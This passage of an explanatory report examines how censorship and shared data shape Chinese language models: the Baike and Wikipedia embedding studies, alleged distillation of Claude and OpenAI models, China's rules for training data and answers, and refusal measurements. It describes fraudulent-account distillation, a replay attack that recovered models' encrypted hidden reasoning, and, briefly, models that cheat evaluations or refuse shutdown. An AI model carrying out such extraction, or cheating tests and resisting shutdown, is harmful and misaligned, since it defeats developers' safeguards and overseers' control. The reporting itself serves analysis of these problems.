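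Baike had no page on the June 4th Incident (the Chinese name for the 1989 Tiananmen killings) or on the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the 1989 protest movement, they received an automatic error message. They caution that without Baidu's internal list, nobody can say how many pages are missing because of censorship.

The block also harmed Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts cite research on an earlier block, in 2005, which found that even editors outside mainland China contributed less after losing their mainland readers. By 2019 Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which made it the more attractive source of training text.

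To see whether the difference carries over into software, Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. For a political word t, such as "democracy", they calculated

s(t) = average similarity of t to positive words − average similarity of t to negative words

They did this with embeddings from Baike and from Wikipedia, then divided the difference by the standard deviation to get an effect size, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. One set of positive and negative words came from Communist Party propaganda themes, such as stability and chaos. The other came from a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words. A negative number means that Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia:

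| Subject | Propaganda themes | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The results for democracy, social control and the Party hold for both sets of words, but those for freedom and collective action appear only with the propaganda themes. In the last row, Baike unexpectedly appears more favorable to dissidents than Wikipedia does on the general dictionary. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baike contains too little about dissidents for the embeddings to show a clear attitude. Of 18 dissidents, two thirds had more links on Wikipedia, although it is much smaller. Removing a subject completely may therefore leave a model with little information about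 it, instead of the bias that selective censorship produces.

Yang and Roberts then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative. The programs learned from the same labelled headlines and differed only in their embeddings. On about 12,600 headlines containing political terms, the programs with Baike and Wikipedia embeddings were about equally accurate (82.84% and 81.60% for the best kind of program) but made different mistakes. In one headline, for example, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A program with Baike embeddings labelled it negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers labelled it positive.

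This kind of difference makes a second model useful as a checker, and here it came from the text alone. But the gap was much smaller in the best programs. For headlines about freedom, it was about a third as large as in the simplest ones. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias.

They expected similar effects in the larger language models of the time but did not test any. Those models were seldom trained on just one encyclopedia. The first ERNIE was trained on both Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, so its data would have included both the censored and uncensored accounts.

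## English web text and Western model outputs in Chinese models

The Chinese text that anyone can download is far too little to train the largest current models. The multilingual corpus mC4 holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 40 billion of Chinese, according to *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024). Training a single experimental model for that paper took two or three passes through the Chinese part. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

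A developer who wants that much text has to add other languages, computer code, privately collected material or text written by models. Adding English web pages, which Chinese and Western developers can both download, or answers written by Western models could make Chinese and Western models more alike.

English text is available in the necessary quantity. RedPajama-V2, a lightly filtered public web corpus, has 20 trillion English tokens. mC4 has about 67 English tokens for every Chinese one, whereas Common Crawl, the web archive it was built from, has only about nine times as much English as Chinese by file size. One possible reason for the difference is that mC4's developers used a similar line-length filter for every language. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same thing, so the filter may have discarded more Chinese text.

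### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek publishes the total size of its corpus and describes its contents in general terms. The table compares this with what is public about mC4:

| | mC4 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Over 6.3 trillion | Over 32 trillion |
| English | 2.7 trillion (about 43%) | Not disclosed |
| Chinese | 40 billion (about 0.6%) | Not disclosed |
| Code | Not counted separately | Not disclosed |
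| Source of the web pages | Common Crawl | Not disclosed |

DeepSeek started from the corpus for its previous model, V3, and built a larger multilingual part to capture little-known facts from different cultures. It describes mathematics and programming as core components, and it gave particular attention to scientific papers and technical reports. Much of this technical material is probably the same in any country, because Chinese and American programmers use the same programming languages and scientists publish mostly in English.

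DeepSeek's own tests also suggest that V4-Pro was trained on a great deal of English text. Before post-training, when the model's knowledge came almost entirely from the corpus, it scored 85.6% on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, and 90.1% on MMLU, an English exam covering many subjects. It scored 93.1% on C-Eval, a comparable exam in Chinese. A model trained on Chinese text alone could hardly score so well in English. But the scores don't show which English pages were in the corpus, or whether Western developers used the same ones.

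Smaller Chinese projects such as ChineseWebText and ChuXin used some of the same raw data as Western developers, but they date from 2023 and 2024 and aren't evidence of what the leading companies use now.

Published language shares would only put an upper limit on the overlap. For two corpora of equal size, the limit is

shared text ≤ sum over all categories of min(a, b)

where a and b are the shares of a category, such as English, in the two corpora. Take an invented example. A Chinese corpus is 45% English, 30% Chinese and 25% code, and a Western one is 70% English, 5% Chinese and 25% code. They can share at most 45 + 5 + 25 = 75% of their text. They may share much less, because two developers can download the same archive and keep different pages.

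Even a 75% overlap would allow large differences, because the remaining quarter of a 32-trillion-token corpus is 8 trillion tokens, more than all of mC4.

### How Western models' answers reach Chinese ones

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer writes a large number of questions, sends them to a "teacher" model, discards the poor answers, and trains a "student" model on the rest. Some developers also collect the teacher's reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is valuable because training on it teaches the student how to reach an answer, so American companies try to hide it.

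A company can distill using only its own models. DeepSeek made V4 by training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training one model to imitate them all. So a Chinese company's use of distillation is not evidence that it copies Western models.

The best evidence that Chinese researchers train on Western models' outputs comes from their own papers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4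 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice exists, but not how much Western output went into Alibaba's main models.

Developers can also buy model outputs. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors and used them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct collection. An American company can close a suspicious account, but it has little control over conversations its customers have already saved.

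Some Western model output gets into Chinese training data unintentionally. People publish articles they wrote with ChatGPT and paste chatbot answers into forums, and web crawlers collect these pages. DeepSeek removes web text that looks mass-produced or follows a template, to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. That filter should catch pages generated in bulk, but it may miss a single pasted answer, which looks much like ordinary writing. Western developers collect the same pages, so Chinese and Western models learn from some of the same chatbot output.

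### The accusations

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). OpenAI also wrote that Chinese companies had moved beyond copying reasoning to pipelines that combine machine-written data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences.

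Anthropic published numbers eleven days later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it says the companies went through services that resell access. In September it released a second report, which named seven Chinese developers. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the MiniMax entry from The Free Press Journal:

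| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused of secretly running a service that resells access to American models |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

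The September report also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. According to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June. Those dates overlap with the period in the table, so the two accusations partly concern the same exchanges.

Anthropic says the accounts it linked to Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 3,500 accounts to a single campaign because they shared this instruction.

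The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their influence. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens (an assumption, since their length isn't public), the total would be about 755 billion tokens, or 2.4% of a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's. But developers use such text mainly in post-training, where a small amount can have a large effect. The Shanghai researchers used only 10,750 examples.

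Most of the alleged copying concerned skills. According to Anthropic's February post, all three companies wanted Claude's ability to write code, use tools or reason through problems. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, using it as the scoring model in reinforcement learning. Training on those grades could pass on some of Claude's judgement about what makes a good answer, as well as its skills.

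DeepSeek's other alleged use of Claude would have made the models differ more. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Training on a Western model's outputs doesn't necessarily give a Chinese model the same outlook, because the Chinese developer chooses what to ask for.

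In July, American officials were already accusing Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By September it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users, and it attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

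That figure comes from IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article also covers an October report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This later claim is less certain because its sources were anonymous and none of the three companies had confirmed it.

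### The replies

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote in February. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment in June from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). It did not respond to Reuters in November either.

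On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting the abilities of American models since 2024. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

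The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate. Anthropic objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse American developers, too, of training on other people's work without permission. But a Chinese model that learned from Claude's answers will resemble Claude in some ways whether or not its developer was entitled to use them.

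People also disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese models owe many of their newer skills to Western models if the official is right, and fewer if the other two are.

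### Evidence from outside the companies

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and the timing of requests, supported in some cases by other companies that saw the same activity. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not released the records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and it used its February post to argue for restrictions on selling chips to China. Even complete records would mainly show what someone asked Claude, and would be much weaker evidence of what a developer did with the answers.

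In July, independent researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claims against Kimi K3, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In August, "Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, gave the accusers some support. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, American companies encrypt their models' hidden reasoning, but the researchers recovered it by sending the encrypted blocks to a weaker model without the newer protections. "Stolen Thoughts" suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain such reasoning, and it also implicated Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

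In a September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of a similar replay attack. The paper makes that accusation more plausible by showing that the technique works, but it doesn't establish how much reasoning Moonshot collected or whether Moonshot trained on it.

Similar answers don't by themselves show that a Chinese model was trained on a Western model's outputs. A Chinese model may introduce itself as ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or because it learned from the many web pages in which a chatbot says it is ChatGPT. Two models may also give the same answer because both learned it from the same page. A better test would use text that never appeared on the web. For example, Anthropic could plant unusual phrases in its answers to suspicious accounts and see whether a Chinese model later reproduced them.

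### How far the overlap goes

There is good evidence that Chinese and Western models were trained on some of the same English text and on outputs from some of the same Western models, but it does not measure how much they share. The overlap is probably greatest in code, mathematics and science, where Chinese and Western developers want the same material, and lower for Chinese politics, since Chinese developers may filter English pages as well as Chinese ones.

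Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models. A product from an American company may therefore use weights that a Chinese company trained.

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. It says that DeepSeek did much the same with requests that arrived through certain outside programming tools. If this is true, some people who asked Kimi for a second opinion on Claude's work got Claude again. Researchers who compare the two through Moonshot's online service might also find a similarity that the models themselves don't have. They can avoid this by running Kimi's downloaded weights on their own computers.

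Distillation may become a weaker source of overlap if American companies succeed in blocking it. Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. However, the sources behind the October report said the Chinese companies responded by turning to OpenAI. Models that have already learned from Claude also keep what they learned, and can pass it on when their developers use them to train later models.

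## What Chinese rules require of training data and answers

Chinese developers can train on English web pages and Western models' answers, but those that offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must screen this text and test the chatbot's output. The rules apply to the pretraining data, the post-training and the service filter. They strictly limit answers on a few political subjects but only fairly loosely limit how much foreign text a model learns from.

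### Which rules are binding

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, binding since August 2023, require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve from prosperity to friendliness, and to avoid generating content that the authorities prohibit. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo an assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

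*外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to that public or, in principle, to a multinational whose Chinese staff use an internal chatbot. A provider that does serve the public is legally responsible, as a producer of online content, for what its model writes.

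The numerical limits came later, in a technical document that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) reproduces it in English. A company that files a service should carry out the assessment in this document and submit a report, signed by at least three senior people if the company did the assessment itself. The company can use a different method if it explains the method and proves that it works equally well.

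GB/T 45654-2025 turned most of that document into a national standard. "GB" stands for national standard and "T" for recommended, so companies have no direct legal duty to follow it. But one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, and a company that ignores it still has to convince the CAC that its service is safe. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

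| Document | In effect since | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Binding |
| TC260 technical document | February 2024 | Guidance for the assessment behind a filing |
| GB/T 45654-2025, on services | 1 November 2025 | Recommended standard |
| GB/T 45652-2025, on training data | 1 November 2025 | Recommended standard |

Roughly 40 organisations drafted GB/T 45654-2025, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the Institute of Automation, which built ChineseWebText. The big developers therefore probably thought they could meet the standard's limits.

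### What counts as unlawful content

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first 29 apply to both training data and answers. The last two apply to answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical advice.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values (8) | Inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits |
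| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other grounds |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing copyright and other intellectual property; breaching business ethics; revealing trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations |
| Violating other people's rights (7) | Harming physical or mental health; misusing a person's likeness; damaging reputation; damaging honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations |
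| Failing special services (2) | Seriously inaccurate answers; answers too unreliable to help |

Western developers also try to keep pornography, ethnic hatred and private information out of their models' answers. The main difference is in the first three risks, which are broad and political. The standard turns the "core socialist values" into a list of things to avoid and does not describe how a model that holds those values would handle, say, a family dispute. If Chinese models have distinctive values outside politics, this list is unlikely to be the main cause.

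The list also doesn't name any events, so a developer has to decide whether a factual account of the 1989 killings in Beijing "harms the national image". A cautious developer may remove more than the CAC would require.

### How developers screen training data

Before collecting text from a source, the developer takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it carries any of the 29 risks, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the text again and must discard the source if the share is above 5%. It then filters all the remaining text using keywords, classifiers, human checks or a mixture of these.

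The 5% limit can remove a great deal of lawful text. Take two websites with a million pages each:

| | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful share | 6% | 4% |
| Unlawful pages | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Lawful pages | 940,000 | 960,000 |
| Result | The developer drops the whole site | The developer keeps the site and filters it |
| Lawful pages lost before filtering | 940,000 | 0 |

The developer loses 940,000 lawful pages because of a difference of two percentage points. The developer may also measure that difference incorrectly, because the standard sets no sample size for this test. If it samples 100 pages from each site and drops any site with more than five unlawful pages in the sample, it has a 21% chance of wrongly dropping the second site and a 44% chance of wrongly keeping the first.

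The result also depends on what counts as one source. Under the standard, a source can be a domain name, a data supplier or a whole open dataset. Suppose a dataset combines ten equally large sites, nine with 4% unlawful content and one with 10%. A developer that tests each site separately has to drop the tenth, but one that tests the dataset as a whole finds 4.6% and can keep all ten.

In politics, the limit mainly affects sources that write a lot about China. Suppose an American newspaper has a million articles online, and a Chinese developer considers 20,000 of them, or 2%, harmful to China's image. The developer can keep the newspaper and filter out those articles. But it would have to drop all of a news site run by Chinese dissidents abroad, including any film reviews. Training data that follows this rule could cover chemistry or the French Revolution nearly as well as a Western model's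 data does, but contain very little independent writing on Chinese politics.

Spam makes the effect less predictable. If pornographic advertising fills more than 5% of a Chinese forum, the developer cannot use any of the forum, including its political discussions and cooking tips.

### Foreign text and the final check

The standard permits foreign training data. It requires several sources for each language, and developers who need foreign data must "reasonably combine" it with domestic data. The Chinese word translated as "foreign" covers everything outside the mainland, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither the standard nor its assessment method gives a ratio, so examiners must judge what is reasonable. A developer with a mostly English corpus could argue that its mixture is reasonable because so much good scientific text is in English.

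The 2024 technical document barred developers from using information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies, presumably including Chinese Wikipedia. The training-data chapter of the 2025 standard has no such clause, though blocked sites are still subject to the 5% limit and the filter.

After the training data is filtered, the examiner checks it in two ways. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

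These checks are less demanding than they may sound. A corpus made only of the second site above would pass the human check without any filtering, since 96% of its pages are lawful. To pass the machine check, a developer would have to filter out about half of the 40,000 unlawful pages, if the checking software recognises all of them. The machine check may be easier than this in practice, because a developer can filter and check with the same kind of classifier, which will probably miss the same pages both times.

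If unlawful items are of average length, the two percent that could remain in a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's would be 640 billion tokens. The rules reduce the amount of forbidden text, but a model can learn a subject from a few documents that a filter missed. A model trained on a corpus that passes both checks could therefore still learn about forbidden subjects, such as what happened in 1989.

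### The companion standard on training data

GB/T 45652-2025, a data security standard that China adopted in April 2025, includes record-keeping rules for training data. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* summarises the adopted version. Developers must attach the origin of every item, such as its web address, to the item itself. If they train on text that another model wrote, they must also record that model's version and when they obtained the text.

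CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) translates an earlier, more detailed draft because CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published the translation. The draft requires developers who fine-tune on model-written text to filter out any that carries one of the 29 risks.

A Chinese company that follows the draft's rules can train on Claude's answers about programming, but it has to remove a frank answer about Xinjiang if it judges that the answer harms the national image. It also has to keep a record that the text came from Claude. A regulator with access to those records could settle much of the dispute over distillation, but outsiders can't see them.

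### How models must answer

Developers also have to test the trained model. They must write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and update them at least once a month. Each assessment uses at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people judge them and when software does.

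The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. To meet the 90% requirement, a developer therefore has to change the model itself, not just add a service filter. The standard suggests retraining the model with the test questions and fine-tuning it on examples that human reviewers have approved. Providers must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter unlawful content. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers choose their own.

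The 90% requirement alone wouldn't ensure that a model follows the rules on politics. The test needs only 50 questions on each of the three most political risks (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism), or 150 out of 2,000. A model could fail all 150, pass everything else and still score 92.5%.

The refusal test closes this gap. Developers write a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The examiner asks at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those asked. If a 500-question bank had the minimum of 60 questions on the three political risks, a model that answered those and refused the rest would refuse only 88% of the bank and would probably fail.

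A model also can't meet the rules by refusing every question. Developers write another 500 or more questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse at most 5% of them. These questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each of the nine Chinese subjects needs at least 20 questions, so a model that avoided China altogether would refuse at least 36% of a 500-question bank.

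A compliant model therefore needs approved answers as well as refusals. If a user asks how China chooses its leaders, a general chatbot should not refuse, since this is an ordinary question about the political system, but its answer should not harm the national image. The developer has to teach it an answer that meets both requirements, for example by training it on official descriptions or on answers its reviewers have approved.

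Approved answers may affect users more than refusals do. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a user who gets a fluent answer has no sign that criticism was left out. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese model discusses China freely.

Some refusals have a less political explanation. The developer of a specialised service, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, can leave history or culture out of the questions it must answer, but then has to add them to the questions it must refuse. General-purpose models are better for comparing models from different countries, since a bank's chatbot may refuse to discuss the Ming dynasty as well as Tiananmen.

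The tests barely cover the failures that worry alignment researchers. The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for uses such as writing malware or making biological weapons. But its question banks cover only the 31 risks, which do not include deceiving the user or gaming a test. A Chinese and a Western model could therefore behave the same way in this respect without the Chinese assessment showing it.

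### Filing and registration

The CAC controls developers mainly through the filing system. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices, open to products that call a model already on file. ABC Color points out that these figures count services and applications, so they don't show how many different models China has.

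An application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. App stores have begun to collect this information. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

The same rules apply to foreign services offered to the public in China, and the CAC can have other agencies block those that don't comply. Foreign companies usually build on a Chinese model that is already on file, so their products can give the same political answers as that model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of Mercedes-Benz, whose assistant for Chinese drivers uses a ByteDance model. Siemens, however, completed a filing for its own model.

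### Audits and campaigns

GB/T 45654-2025 is also a reference for regulators and outside examiners, and its appendix describes what an audit involves. For example, the examiner reads at least 10% of the records on data sources, checks at least 1,000 self-collected items for proof of origin, and asks the model questions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that CAC officials were testing models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive.

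The CAC also runs periodic campaigns called "Clear and Bright" against what it considers the worst problems online. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included services that had not filed, poor management of training data and unlabelled AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors. Labels identify text or pictures as machine-made, but have little effect on what a model has learned.

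It is hard to know how carefully developers follow the data rules. CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Developers also write their own test questions and can make them easier than those a hostile user would ask.

The rules on answers are probably easier to enforce than those on data. Any official can ask a chatbot about Xi Jinping and read the reply. Checking a trillion-token corpus requires access to the company's records and a lot of computing, and forbidden material that a careless filter lets through may never show up in answers if post-training teaches the model to avoid it. A busy developer therefore has good reason to spend more effort on the answers. If most do, Chinese models will contain more information about forbidden subjects than their answers reveal.

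### Open-weight models abroad

The Interim Measures don't require a developer to censor a model for users in other countries. Publishing weights for people abroad to download is not obviously a service to the public in mainland China, and a foreign company that runs the weights for foreign customers doesn't have to file. The downloaded weights also don't include the Chinese operator's service filter.

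But the rules can affect a model's weights, and so its answers wherever it is used. A developer that has filtered its corpus and trained its model to pass the answer tests would find it easier to release that model everywhere than to make a separate version for foreigners. Researchers found censorship in R1's downloaded weights, as one would expect if DeepSeek did this, but that doesn't prove that the filing tests were the reason.

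Separate export rules may soon affect which model weights leave China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments open until 15 November. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. Only four Chinese models had reached 2 trillion parameters by late October, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and none was thought to have passed the training threshold.

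The proposal exempts technology that is already public and would give developers who open-source a model an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) said that offering foreigners a model through an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting it. The ministry says it aims to prevent misuse and keep AI under control, and none of the three conditions concerns a model's political answers.

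The draft would also ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Both are legal categories of information that matters to national security. The draft makes exceptions for important data that is lawfully public and, under certain conditions, for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. If the rule takes effect, a developer that wants to sell its models abroad may avoid such data, or train a second model on it for use in China. The models foreigners can download might then lack some knowledge that domestic ones have.

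The controls were still a proposal when the law firm wrote on 17 November, but since 16 October companies have had to register before transferring ownership of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed partly at open-source releases.

### Other changes in late 2026

On 14 September TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It has no legal force, but the CAC uses it to classify risks in filing, according to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026), a South Korean commentary. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), another OhmyNews commentary, reports that the framework lists unlawful information that threatens the state's ideological security alongside models that cheat in evaluations or refuse to shut down. Such frameworks tend to become national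 standards, and if this one does, Chinese developers may have to test for deception as well as political obedience.

The National Data Administration published draft rules on 26 November to make more data available for AI, with comments due by 6 December. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) reports that the draft would apply China's system of property rights in data to AI. Clearer rights could help domestic platforms sell their text to other developers, which would make Chinese models more like one another and less like Western ones. They could equally give platforms stronger grounds for denying competitors access to that text.

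## How far answers on Chinese politics differ

Chinese developers have to teach their models approved answers as well as refusals, so refusal counts alone would understate how far Chinese and Western models differ on politics. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured refusals and the length and accuracy of answers. On average, the Chinese models refused more, wrote less and made more serious errors. But most of the models tested date from 2023, and some newer Chinese models refuse less often but repeat the government's position more.

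### 145 questions, nine models

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models. Each question asked the model to introduce a person, event, organisation or law, such as the "Tank Man" of 1989 or the lawyer Pu Zhiqiang. They took the subjects from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site.

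A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers asked each model the same questions in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English. They asked Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese and could not complete all 100 conversations with it. They counted a response as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable".

| Model | Developer's country | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
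|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | About 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| Three GPT models (OpenAI) | United States | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% |
| Two Llama 2 models (Meta) | United States | 2023 | Up to 2.8% | Not measured |

The inaccuracy rate for Ernie Bot is calculated from the paper's regression results. Pan and Xu left out the Llama models because those models sometimes answered Chinese questions in English, and translating the answers into Chinese could have added errors.

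The Chinese model that refused least refused more than three times as often as the Western model that refused most. If the developer's country made no difference, the four Chinese models would have the four highest refusal rates by chance only once in 126 times. That calculation treats the nine models as independent, which they are not, since three come from OpenAI and two are versions of Llama 2.

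The researchers sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, so ordinary users may see more censorship than these figures show. When the researchers tried the services by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased the conversation.

### What the wrong answers looked like

An answer was "completely inaccurate" if it left out the key parts of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccuracy in the Chinese models:

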